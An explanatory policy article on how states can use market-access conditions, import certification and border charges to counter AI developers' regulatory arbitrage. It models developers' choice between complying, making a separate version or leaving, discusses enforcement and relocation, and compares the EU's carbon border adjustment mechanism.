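# Market-access conditions and border measures against AI regulatory arbitrage

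## What is regulatory arbitrage in AI, and how can access to a market counter it?

Suppose a state requires AI developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, before releasing them. Companies on its territory must spend weeks and money on the tests. A developer in a country without such a law skips them and sells its model over the internet to the same customers. The share of untested models those customers use may then grow, because the foreign developer has lower costs and gets to market sooner.

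Similar conditions already exist. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of them, and only nine of those had the result published at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests in private, so the count measures disclosure and is weak evidence of how much testing took place. Some of these companies sell well beyond China. Z.AI, one of the nine companies, offers its models through Amazon's American cloud service, The Straits Times reported in *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

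Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where or how to do something so that stricter rules do not apply. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, compares it to merchants avoiding a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast, in another jurisdiction. An AI developer can do the same by training or releasing a model from a country with laxer laws, without moving its whole business. *When AI Rules Diverge*, a post on the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog, describes companies that exploit permissive jurisdictions and reach restrictive ones through intermediaries.

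Leakage is the share of a rule's intended risk reduction that is lost because the risky activity grows where the rule does not apply. The term comes from climate policy, where a carbon price in one country can shift steelmaking and its emissions to another. Suppose testing removes 60 units of expected harm from the models that domestic developers sell, but untested foreign models then gain enough users to add 15. Leakage is 15 divided by 60, or a quarter. Expected harm from AI is far harder to measure than tonnes of carbon dioxide, but the ratio gives a way to judge a remedy by how much of the 15 units it removes. Leakage can also happen without arbitrage, because a foreign developer can gain customers as a result of the law without doing anything in response to it.

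### Relocation, lost sales and harm that crosses borders

A strict rule can fall short if developers relocate and train or release their models from a jurisdiction with looser rules. Marwala expects this of developers who find safety audits too burdensome, though he names none that has done so. The rule can also fall short if a domestic developer stays and runs the required tests but loses customers to foreign rivals that do not.

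The remaining channel, cross-border harm, can operate without any change in sales. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that AI-enabled phishing can target people in any country, and that someone could release a biological or chemical agent far from where an AI system designed it. A model can therefore harm a state even if no resident has ever bought access to it. Strictly, such harm counts as leakage only to the extent that the rule increased untested activity beyond what already existed.

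A market-access condition is a requirement that a product or service must meet before anyone may sell or use it in a jurisdiction, wherever it comes from. It most directly affects the sales that domestic developers lose to foreign rivals. A foreign rival that must run the same tests to reach the same customers loses its head start with them. It keeps that head start in every other country, so a domestic developer that must test everything it makes still competes with untested products abroad.

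The condition also gives developers less reason to relocate. A developer that moves away must still test any model it sells in its old home market. Testing a model costs about the same whether it is sold in one country or fifty, so moving saves no testing costs on models sold in both places. A developer that can do without the old market still saves money by moving.

A condition on sales is weakest against cross-border harm. It helps if the developer runs the tests once and sells the tested model everywhere. If the developer instead sells a tested version in the strict market and an untested one elsewhere, a phishing gang abroad can still use the untested one. The condition does not affect a developer with no customers in the regulating state, because it has no sales there to lose.

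### The instruments

A state can set product or process conditions for access to its market. A product condition covers only the version of a model offered in that market, which must have passed the required tests. A process condition covers how the developer builds, tests and secures its models everywhere. A duty to protect models against theft is a process condition, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, lists it among the obligations that a state could place on the most advanced developers. A company cannot easily confine good security to one market when the same servers hold the model for all its customers. Marwala's proposed "governance passports", auditable records of how a developer trains, tests and monitors its models, would make disclosure of the process a condition of entry.

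Jurisdictional certification applies to governments rather than individual companies. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would check whether a state's regulation and enforcement meet an agreed standard. Participating states would then prohibit imports of goods whose supply chains integrate AI from uncertified states. This would exclude even careful companies in uncertified states, and it would rely on regulators in certified states to catch careless companies, which would have market access until then.

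A state can also use a border adjustment, which is a charge on imports equal to the cost that its rules impose on domestic producers. The existing example is the border carbon adjustment. *Policy Design Issues for Border Carbon Adjustments* (Kleinman Center, 2026) explains that it aims to equalise the carbon price that foreign and domestic producers pay. A similar charge on AI would remove the cost advantage of an untested model, but the model could still be sold without being tested.

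A ban is the bluntest instrument. If it applies to a named supplier or country regardless of conduct, the developer cannot regain access by changing its behavior. A market-access condition lets developers in if they comply, but regulators must exclude those that fail, or foreign developers can ignore it.

All of these measures act on what comes into a market, whereas with export controls a state withholds chips, models or know-how from others. A market-access condition works if the developer wants the market's customers, and an export control works if the buyer cannot get what is withheld elsewhere. Trager, Kreps and Harack make the same distinction in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the certification plan. One standard would commit certified states to banning imports that integrate AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and a separate, optional standard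 would commit them to banning exports of inputs such as specialised chips.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to the country's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports and required exporters to register any transfer of them in the meantime, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Straits Times counts 23 AI technologies among them, including the source code and trained parameters of models above certain performance thresholds. The commerce ministry gave the risk of misuse by non-state actors as one reason, so safety can motivate export controls as well as import conditions. But the supplying state decides whether to impose export controls, so a country worried about untested foreign models cannot count on another government to hold them back.

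### How AI reaches a customer

An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers and receive answers. The provider controls the customer's account, can refuse requests, and can change or withdraw the model for everyone at once. A regulator can therefore direct conditions on API access at the provider, though the provider may have no office, staff or assets in the regulating state. Where a foreign developer sells through a cloud company, as Z.AI does, the cloud company may be easier to regulate.

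An application is a service that people use in a browser or on a phone, such as a chatbot or a writing assistant. Its maker often uses a model developed by another company, either renting it through an API or running it itself. The maker can switch models without users noticing. A state that regulates the application has to find out which model it uses, and the company the state can most easily question may not know how the developer tested that model.

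A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download and run the model. Trager and colleagues note that running an advanced model takes much less computing power than creating one, so many more people can use a published model than could have built it. They can do so without buying anything from the developer, and the developer can't cut them off by closing an account.

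The import ban proposed by Trager and colleagues would apply to goods whose supply chains embody AI. This is broad enough to cover both a car steered by a model and a drug that contains no software but was discovered with a model's help. An inspector can in principle examine the car's software, but nothing in the drug shows which model the chemists used. Trager and colleagues also warn that global supply chains can make AI products nearly inscrutable to regulators unless they can rely on one another's standards.

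The law can treat the same model differently depending on how it is supplied. Under China's draft, deploying a covered model overseas would count as exporting technology. Access through an API or a web application would face no export restriction, even if the model behind it is restricted, according to a post from an account affiliated with state television, covered in *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (The Business Times, 2026). An importing state has to decide for itself which forms of supply to regulate, and a rule for one form may not cover the others.

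### Companies and their governments

The foreign developer's government also has an interest in whether the developer meets a condition. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game with two levels. In the "local" game, a government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, the government tightens enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and a company may finally withdraw. In the "global" game, several governments do this at once while competing for AI investment and strategic advantage, and companies play them against each other. A condition that one state attaches to its market affects both the competition among firms for customers and the competition among governments.

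A government may therefore support a company that refuses a foreign condition, or make it harder for a willing company to comply. In 2020 the first Trump administration threatened to ban the video app TikTok unless its owner sold the app's US assets to an American company. Beijing then added algorithms to its export-control list, according to The Straits Times, so the owner might have needed Chinese permission even if it accepted the American terms. The American condition concerned ownership, but a government could respond the same way when its AI developers face foreign safety tests.

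States can also support their firms by regulating them loosely. Trager and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom among states that do this in the hope of giving their firms an edge. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 rescinded several of his predecessor's safety measures, and Lancieri and colleagues interpret it as a possible invitation to companies to move operations to the United States. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that the Trump administration may treat foreign rules on American models as overreach.

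Such a government has an argument beyond self-interest. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, endorses the complaint that the European Union coerces other countries when it spreads its rules through market access. It objects that people live under rules that they had no democratic part in making and that ignore local circumstances. This objection is stronger against a process condition, which governs conduct everywhere, than against a product condition, which governs what the regulating state's residents buy.

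Suspicion also has some basis in practice, because states use market access for purposes other than safety. Executives told Jiemian, in *China's AI firms hit fragmented global rules as overseas expansion gathers pace*, that regulators in parts of Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa frequently require foreign AI companies to take a domestic partner or keep data onshore. The trade scholar Susan Ariel Aaronson observes that governments can shape AI regulation to favour local competitors, whether or not they intend to discriminate. A developer's government may find it hard to tell whether another country's safety test is sincere or a trade barrier.

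Companies do not always push for lax rules. A firm that already faces strict rules at home would like its rivals to face them too. According to Trager and colleagues, this wish for a level playing field probably contributed to American industry's support for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025), the journal article behind the two-level model, describes a trade-off for governments between the risk of arbitrage and the risk of fragmentation, in which each country's separate demands break up the market.

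### Do rules drive AI work abroad?

The case for access conditions depends on a premise that is disputed. Developers and their allies say that safety rules cause a country to lose its AI industry. In May 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI's chief executive had warned that the company might leave the European Union if EU regulations proved too heavy. At the Paris AI summit of 2025 the American vice president, J.D. Vance, said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) cites a figure from the research organisation RAND that Chinese language models went from 3 to 13 percent of the global market in the two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

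That figure shows how quickly customers can switch suppliers, but not that regulation made them switch. A cheap and capable new model set off the shift, and the largest gains came in developing countries.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects the premise that looser regulation brings an advantage in AI. He argues that investment flows towards regulated markets, that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and that a lead gained by dropping safeguards would not last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, so applying it to AI is an inference. The shrinking gap also weakens his case in one respect, because when a rival's model is nearly as good, customers give up little by switching to it and sales shift more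 easily.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* takes the economic objection seriously, but answers that rules can be made lighter and that most of the gains from AI will probably come from using it widely rather than developing it. If so, a country that loses some development loses less than it fears, though it still has a safety problem if the models its people widely use are untested. Costs also fall unevenly. Marwala and Völkerrechtsblog both observe that small companies cannot afford the legal and technical staff that large ones deploy across many regimes, so a rule that a large company can absorb might still push a start-up out.

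The cost of regulation affects both how much access conditions are needed and how strongly they are resisted. If Abiri is right that good rules cost developers little, few will leave, and foreign developers can meet the same condition cheaply. If ITIF is right that they cost a great deal, leakage will be larger and the condition more necessary, but foreign developers will have more reason to refuse it, and their governments more reason to back them.

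## When does a foreign developer comply, make a separate version, or leave the market?

A foreign developer that intends to obey the law can respond to a market-access condition in three ways. It can change its model to meet the condition and sell that version everywhere. It can make a compliant version for the regulated market and keep selling the original elsewhere. Or it can stop selling in the regulated market.

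Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, split the choice into two decisions. The company decides whether the regulated market is worth staying in and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant version in other countries too. They were forecasting whether the European Union's planned AI Act would produce a "Brussels Effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules to the rest of the world. The effect is "de facto" when companies sell EU-compliant products abroad because that is more profitable than keeping two versions, even if no foreign legislature acts.

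### The comparison of profits

A simple version of the comparison needs five quantities. R_E is the developer's revenue in the regulated market and R_W is its revenue everywhere else. F is the cost of meeting the condition, such as tests, documentation and engineering. D is the cost of keeping a separate version for the regulated market. The last, q, is the share of R_W that the developer loses if it sells the compliant version everywhere, perhaps because that version refuses more requests or reaches customers later than a rival's. Leaving aside the ordinary costs of running the business, the options earn:

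- One version everywhere: R_E + (1 − q)R_W − F
- Two versions: R_E + R_W − F − D
- Leaving the regulated market: R_W

R_E and F appear in both options for staying in the market, so they don't affect the choice between one version and two. That choice depends on whether the revenue lost abroad, q times R_W, is larger than D. The developer stays only if R_E is larger than F plus the smaller of q times R_W and D.

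The figures below are invented for illustration. R_W is 80, F is 5 and D is 4 throughout.

| Illustrative case | One version everywhere | Two versions | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_E 20, q 3% | **92.6** | 91 | 80 |
| R_E 20, q 10% | 87 | **91** | 80 |
| R_E 12, q 10% | 79 | **83** | 80 |

With q at 3 percent, selling only the compliant version loses the developer 2.4 in sales abroad. That is less than the 4 it would spend on a second version, so it sells the compliant version everywhere. At 10 percent the loss is 8, and the developer earns more by selling two versions. It switches at 5 percent, where the two costs are equal. The law is the same at 3 and 10 percent, but the regulating state gets worldwide compliance at 3 percent and only a local version at 10 percent, because customers elsewhere mind the change more.

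The analysis so far assumes a product condition. A process condition applies to the developer's work everywhere, so making a separate version is no longer an option. When R_E is 20 and q is 10 percent, the developer earns 87 by complying worldwide and 80 by leaving. It therefore complies, and the regulating state gets more than it would have from a product condition. When R_E is 12, complying earns only 79, so the developer leaves, whereas a product condition would have kept it in the market with a local version.

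With q at 10 percent, the developer accepts a product condition if the regulated market is worth more than 9 to it, and a process condition only if it is worth more than 13. Between those values, a demand for worldwide safeguards makes the developer leave the market. Exit protects residents from the untested model, as long as they cannot get it some other way, but it does not reduce harm that crosses borders. The developer keeps selling the unchanged model to the rest of the world, as it would have done with a local version, so the state loses the tested product and gains nothing abroad.

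A regulator setting the condition does not know these numbers. The developer has a much better idea of them and has a reason to exaggerate F and q while legislators are still drafting. In the case where it would earn 87 by complying worldwide and 80 by leaving, it can still threaten to leave, although leaving would cost it 7.

The developer's size also matters, because F is the same for small and large developers. If q is 3 percent, a company with a tenth of the revenue, 2 in the regulated market and 8 elsewhere, would earn 4.8 by selling one version everywhere and 8 by leaving the regulated market. A condition that a large developer would accept can therefore drive small foreign developers out of the market, unless the regulator scales the requirements to the developer's size or to the risk its models pose.

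In a fuller version of the comparison, Siegmann and Anderljung also count the extra cost per customer of supplying the compliant product abroad and the cost of proving compliance to other countries' regulators, which is lower if the developer can reuse its EU paperwork. They assume a product that meets EU rules meets everyone else's. This assumption fails if two states impose incompatible rules, and the developer must then make separate versions or give up a market, however small q is.

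### What makes compliance pay

Siegmann and Anderljung identify five factors that make a de facto Brussels Effect more likely: favourable market properties (chiefly size), stringent regulation, regulatory capacity, inelastic demand, and a high cost of keeping products separate. Each changes one or more of the quantities above.

A larger regulated market raises R_E, so the developer gives up more by leaving. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15 percent or more, based on three rough estimates. Europe accounted for about 20 percent of AI spending in 2021, the European Commission estimated 22 percent by assuming that AI follows the wider software market, and the EU produced about 15 percent of world output. The illustrative split of 20 and 80 is therefore roughly what an average company in that market would have faced in 2021, though individual developers may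 sell far more or less in Europe.

The size of the rest of the world also matters, because if R_W is small, losing a few percent of it costs less than making a second version. None of this applies unless the developer sells in both places. Siegmann and Anderljung contrast chemicals, a global industry in which EU rules spread widely, with metals, where companies are mostly regional and EU rules did not spread. Strict rules also spread more easily in a market with a few large companies. Each has more revenue over which to spread F, and if all of them adopt the strict version, none loses customers to a laxer rival. Google and Facebook both applied the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide.

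A condition can change what a developer sells elsewhere only if it requires something that other states do not already require. But stricter requirements raise F, and usually q, and past some point the developer leaves the market. An outright ban on a kind of AI system has little chance of spreading this way, because it leaves no compliant version to sell abroad.

Regulatory capacity is the expertise, consistency and enforcement power behind a rule. Skilled regulators can reach the same level of safety at a lower F. The Commission's draft of the AI Act required that training data for high-risk systems be "free of errors and complete", though the accompanying explanatory text was milder. Siegmann and Anderljung call this requirement, on a common-sense reading, nearly impossible to meet technically. They also doubted whether regulators would have enough staff. The Commission expected each member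 state to hire between one and 25 extra people, and most developers of high-risk systems would assess their own compliance. Ireland is the lead regulator for several of the largest American technology companies under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. A 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 98 percent of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved.

Demand is inelastic when customers keep buying despite a higher price or a somewhat worse product. It tends to be inelastic in the regulated market if the condition covers imports, because customers cannot buy the unregulated version from abroad. Consumers will not move abroad for a better product. Businesses are more mobile, and a few might move operations out of the country if the rules made an important tool much more expensive, though Siegmann and Anderljung expect this to affect decisions about new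 facilities more than existing ones.

Outside the regulated market, the compliant version competes with versions that never had to comply, so customers there are more sensitive to any loss of quality. This is the main reason q would be high, but q can also be low or even negative. Buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, as a sign of quality. A developer that could market "tested to EU standards" as an advantage would earn more abroad by complying. Siegmann and Anderljung think this is plausible where customers cannot judge safety for themselves, but they also say buyers might see the compliant version as missing features.

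### Early and late forking

The last determinant, the cost of keeping two versions, is probably the most important for AI, because it depends on where in the production process the versions have to diverge. A developer designs a model, gathers data, trains the model, adjusts it for particular uses (fine-tuning), tests it and offers it to customers. Siegmann and Anderljung call a split near the start of this process "early forking". If a rule governs what data a model may learn from, the developer may have to train a second model from scratch, which would lose it much of the economy of scale from serving every customer with one model. D is then very high, and offering one version everywhere looks attractive.

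A separate version costs a developer little if it differs only in changes made near the end of development. When the EU tightened its rules on driver assistance, Tesla cut back its Autopilot feature in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot costs even less to meet separately, since the developer can show a notice to anyone whose internet address is in the EU. Separate versions of hardware cost more. Lancieri and colleagues cite Apple, which moved its phones to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them, as an example of a company adopting the strictest standard globally to avoid making several versions.

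Whether a developer makes one version or two depends heavily on what the safety condition requires, and many of the obvious conditions allow a late fork, where the versions split after training. A filter that blocks requests for help with making a weapon sits on top of the model, and the provider can switch it off by country. Removing dangerous material from the training data requires a fork before training, and few companies would pay to train a large model twice to put the material back. GPT-3, a leading model of 2020, cost an estimated 4.6 million dollars to train. Siegmann and Anderljung note that the computing power used for record-setting models was doubling about every six months, so the cost of a second training run rises steeply for the most capable models.

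A duty to test does not require the developer to pay for a second version, because it tests the same model that it sells in other countries. Customers abroad may therefore benefit from what the tests reveal. But if testing is only a condition of selling in the regulated market, the developer can release the model elsewhere before the tests are finished, and it does not have to fix the problems they uncover in other countries. The most likely result is some delay in the regulated market.

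Other costs favor making a separate version. Rules that require human labor, such as human oversight of automated decisions, cost more to follow with each additional customer. Facebook employed between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, according to a 2021 report that Siegmann and Anderljung cite. Such a company has good reason to limit the expensive service to the market where it is required. Companies that already run separate products are also likely to keep doing so. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected little effect on Chinese companies, which mostly sold at home or had separate products for foreign customers.

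### A forecast from August 2022

From these determinants, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that parts of the AI Act would have a de facto Brussels Effect. They thought it most likely for medical devices and other products already under EU safety law, for software that manages workers, and, with less confidence, for legal technology and some biometric systems. They expected little effect where markets are regional, as with credit scoring and government uses, and only a weak effect from transparency notices.

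They published this three months before the launch of ChatGPT, when the Act was still a draft that imposed no special duties on general-purpose models. They thought an effect on such models was likely in some cases, depending on how the final Act treated them, whether compliance required changes as early as training, and how large the market for high-risk uses became. Their account of how developers choose has held up better than their specific predictions. It is still useful for assessing how much any proposed condition would cost, at what stage of development it would require a separate version, and how much foreign customers would care.

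However, Siegmann and Anderljung's determinants concern companies, their customers and the regulating state, and give almost no role to the developer's own government, which was easier to leave out when they wrote. Lancieri and colleagues (2025) consider a Brussels Effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments now treat AI as a matter of economic sovereignty and geopolitical competition and will resist rules made elsewhere. A home government that penalises its companies for applying foreign rules worldwide raises q, whatever customers think, and makes local versions or exit more likely.

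### Evasion and enforcement

The profit comparison so far covers only lawful choices, but a developer can also keep selling the unchanged model and hope that nobody stops it. Lancieri and colleagues include this option in their "local" game between one state and the companies that sell there. The government can tolerate the evasion or step up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.

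The game has four possible outcomes. In the first, the government does not regulate because it thinks the harm is small, companies have captured the regulator, or enforcement would cost too much. Companies then operate freely and citizens carry the risk. In the second, the government makes enforceable rules, and companies comply and adapt their products locally. Lancieri and colleagues expect this when evasion costs more than compliance or when companies fear tougher rules later. In the third, only some companies comply, and the government lacks the technical ability or the political will to close the gaps. In the fourth, companies withdraw, so the rules stay intact but residents may lose access to the most advanced systems.

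Whether a developer complies also depends heavily on enforcement. In the illustrative figures, with R_E at 20 and q at 3 percent, a developer that ignores the condition earns 100 as long as nobody acts against it, compared with 92.6 from complying. If the only sanction is exclusion from the market, which would cost the developer 20, evasion is more profitable unless the chance of exclusion is above 37 percent, since 37 percent of 20 is the 7.4 that compliance costs.

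Fines may not be enough to make this developer comply. The heaviest penalty in the draft AI Act was 6 percent of worldwide turnover or 30 million euros, whichever was higher. On a turnover of 100, a 6 percent fine would be 6, so the developer would be better off paying it than complying, even if it were certain to be caught. A regulator can fine a company more than once, but the draft also let national authorities order products off the market, and that sanction matters more in this example.

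Exclusion may also be the sanction a government is least willing to use. If hospitals, banks and millions of individuals rely on a model, cutting it off harms them immediately to reduce a risk that may never materialise. A company that expects the government to tolerate evasion has little reason to comply. A state with several adequate suppliers can therefore threaten exclusion more credibly than a state that depends on one, even if their laws and market sizes are the same.

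When some companies comply and others evade, those that comply bear the full cost, while their rivals in the same market bear none and can undercut them. Lancieri and colleagues note that this distorts competition and makes protection uneven. It is also a form of leakage, since users can move from tested models to untested ones without anyone moving abroad. A condition that regulators enforce only against companies with local offices would almost inevitably produce this outcome.

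### Moving the company

Threats to "leave" often blur the difference between withdrawing from a market and relocating the company. An American developer that withdraws from the EU stops selling there without moving. A developer that relocates puts its work under another country's domestic law, but may keep selling to the same customers.

An access condition can weaken the second kind of threat, as the illustrative figures show. Suppose a developer based in the regulating state has revenue of 20 at home and 80 abroad, q is 10 percent, and domestic law covers every model it makes. It earns 87 if it stays. If it moves abroad and the state has no condition on imports, it escapes the rules entirely and earns 100 before the cost of moving. A product condition on imports cuts this to 91, the two-version figure, and a process condition cuts it to 87, so the developer gains nothing by moving. The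 most it would pay to relocate is therefore 13 with no condition, 4 with a product condition and nothing with a process condition. The result is weaker if the home market is smaller. With R_E at 12 and a process condition, the developer would earn 79 by staying and 80 by moving away and abandoning its home customers.

Governments can also try to stop a company from moving abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the US executive branch could block a leading AI developer from leaving, and probably would. The paper considers a company that wants to escape the US government's influence altogether, and would therefore have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property.

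The president has broad powers over all of these except the staff. Under the Export Administration Regulations, sending controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company still owns them. After declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Redwood Research thinks this would cover company funds and model weights. The president can use both powers without new approval from Congress, and violations carry criminal penalties.

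A leading developer could hardly leave in secret. Chip smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, while the developer would have to move millions. Hundreds or thousands of employees would also know of the plan. The company could not easily leave its assets behind and start again either. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, and any bank that wants to do business in America would have to refuse the company as a customer.

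Redwood Research's argument assumes that the White House regards the loss of a leading AI company as a threat to national security. As evidence, Redwood cites official statements from both parties and the government's purchase of a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel. Redwood also assumes that courts would continue to read the emergency powers law broadly. A recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs might suggest otherwise, but Redwood considers that case different because tariffs are taxes rather than prohibitions. Finally, Redwood assumes that companies depend on computing power located in America, though it acknowledges that there are no good estimates of where each company's computing takes place.

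The argument is strong for a sudden, complete departure but weaker for a gradual one. Redwood Research expects a backlash against companies that slowly shift staff and data centres abroad, but it gives thinner evidence for this, and the government has since withdrawn a rule that required companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The argument is also harder to apply to other countries. Few governments have comparable control over chips and banking, and the British government is unlikely to use emergency powers to keep a start-up in London. For the largest American developers, however, the argument suggests that threatening to relocate would give them little leverage against federal safety rules. They could still lose sales to foreign rivals, even if they were banned from leaving.

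Abiri also challenges the relocation threat by questioning whether regulation is what makes companies want to move. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development to places with minimal oversight. Anthropic told the American government in 2025 that developers might have to relocate overseas, but the obstacle it cited was the supply of energy for data centres. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British network for technology companies, 43 percent of founders said they were considering moving their headquarters out of the UK, which does not mean they will move. Tech Nation connected this to shortages of specialised talent and of capital for growing companies.

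Abiri draws on Bradford, who attributes the gap between European and American technology companies mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Bradford accepts that digital regulation also imposes real costs, especially on small firms. If she is right, a state that dropped its AI safety rules would keep few of the companies now considering leaving.

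Abiri's evidence that regulation can attract business is less convincing for safety tests. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies try out new products under supervision. These companies received authorisation 40 percent faster than usual, and those that completed testing successfully attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But companies that complete a sandbox were probably stronger to begin with, and the sandbox eased an existing approval process rather than adding a new one. Abiri also gives a counterexample, the Dodd-Frank Act, which is the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. It raised banks' costs by more than 50 billion dollars a year, and 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs. Relocation is most likely among smaller companies like these, for which F is large relative to revenue and which no government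 would try hard to keep.

A developer can also move part of its work. In a copyright submission to the British government, OpenAI said companies choose where to train models partly according to legal clarity and ease of compliance. Moving a training run means renting computers in another country, which is much easier than moving a company. It gets around any rule that applies only to training on a state's own territory, but not a condition on access to that state's market.

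## How does a carbon border charge stop leakage, and what carries over to AI?

A steelmaker, like an AI developer, can move its work abroad and keep its customers, or stay and lose them to foreign mills that pay nothing for their pollution. The European Union has faced both problems since 2005, when its Emissions Trading System (ETS) began requiring heavy industry to hand over one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) it emits. Its main defence has been to give companies some of their permits free. Cement makers have received free permits since 2013, according to CemNet's *European Commission proposes a more pragmatic ETS*. The EU now plans to withdraw the free permits and put the same carbon cost on imports through the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). Importers began reporting emissions in October 2023 and owe the charge on goods imported from 1 January 2026.

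### From the foreign factory to the bill

CBAM covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Most of these are raw materials, so a company can avoid the charge by turning steel into a simple finished product outside the EU and importing that. On 1 December 2026 the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on stronger rules, which would add 417 products from 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* lists the tests for choosing them: carbon costs make up at least 5 percent of the product's total cost, imports hold at least 10 percent of the EU market, and production emits at least 150,000 tonnes of CO2. The yearly value of the imports covered would rise from 111 billion to 265 billion euros.

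The importer owes the charge, which is based on emissions figures from the foreign producer. According to National Law Review, the producer calculates emissions for each installation and assigns them to the goods made there, including emissions from "precursors", the materials that go into the finished good. This method closely follows the one that EU factories use. An importer without actual figures can use the European Commission's published default values, which are deliberately unattractive. They include a mark-up that the Commission is phasing in, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues CBAM operational rules*. If nobody can identify the country where a precursor was made, the Commission applies the value of the country with the highest emissions for that material.

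An importer can deduct from the border charge a carbon price that the producer has already paid at home. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) explains that the foreign scheme must bind producers and apply to goods sold at home as well as to exports. The deduction covers only what the producer paid after free permits, refunds and other compensation. An independent certifier has to confirm the amount, or the importer can use a default price set by the Commission. The recognised schemes include those of China, India, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom.

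The importer then pays the charge by surrendering certificates, each covering one tonne of CO2. According to *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026), certificate sales begin on 1 February 2027, and importers must declare their 2026 imports and surrender the certificates for them by 30 September 2027. For imports from 2027 onwards, they must also hold enough certificates at the end of each quarter to cover half the emissions in that year's imports so far.

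Take one tonne of steel whose production released 2 tonnes of CO2. Suppose the certificate price is 75 euros and the steelmaker paid 10 euros per tonne of CO2 at home; both prices are illustrative. Before any deduction the importer owes two certificates, worth 150 euros. The 20 euros already paid abroad are worth 0.27 of a certificate, so the importer surrenders 1.73 certificates at a cost of 130 euros:

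2 × (75 − 10) = 130

An EU steelmaker with the same emissions and no free permits would pay 150 euros. The charges on the foreign steel also total 150 euros, with 20 going to its home government and 130 to the EU.

The actual certificate price follows the auction price of EU permits. It was 75.36 euros in the first quarter of 2026, 75.28 in the second and 82.32 in the third, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026*. At the third-quarter price, the importer in the example would owe about 145 euros.

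For now the importer owes much less, because EU steelmakers still receive free permits and importers get a matching deduction. If free permits cover 1.2 of the 2 tonnes that an EU producer emits, the importer owes certificates for 0.8 tonnes. These cost 60 euros, or 40 euros if the whole 20 euros paid abroad still counts. The charge grows as free permits shrink, and under current law it takes full effect in 2034. Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed in July 2026 to move that date to 2038. The proposal would also keep free permits at 15 percent from 2034 to 2037, according to CemNet. Governments and Parliament were still negotiating in November, when Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported a leaked compromise with further concessions to industry.

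### Leakage with and without the charge

A carbon price in one region can raise emissions elsewhere in two ways. Customers in the region switch to imports, and higher production costs there raise the world price, which encourages foreign plants to produce more. *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms* (Clausing, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 study by Coster, Di Giovanni and Méjean found direct evidence of the switch to imports in the import records of French companies.

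Evidence on how much a border charge helps comes mainly from simulations, because importers have not yet paid for any certificates. Clausing and colleagues built a model of world trade from data on 153 aluminium smelters and 892 steel mills. Each plant has its own costs and emissions, and sells wherever it earns most after carbon taxes. They compared a world without carbon prices to one in which the EU and UK charge 100 dollars per tonne of CO2, with and without a border charge.

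| Change compared with no carbon price | Carbon price alone | With border charge |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in the EU and UK (million tonnes) | −93.2 | −91.3 |
| Emissions elsewhere (million tonnes) | +13.6 | +7.9 |
| World emissions (million tonnes) | −79.6 | −83.4 |
| Leakage | 15% | 9% |
| Profits of EU and UK producers (billion dollars) | −17.8 | −15.5 |
| Losses of EU and UK consumers (billion dollars) | −1.2 | −4.4 |

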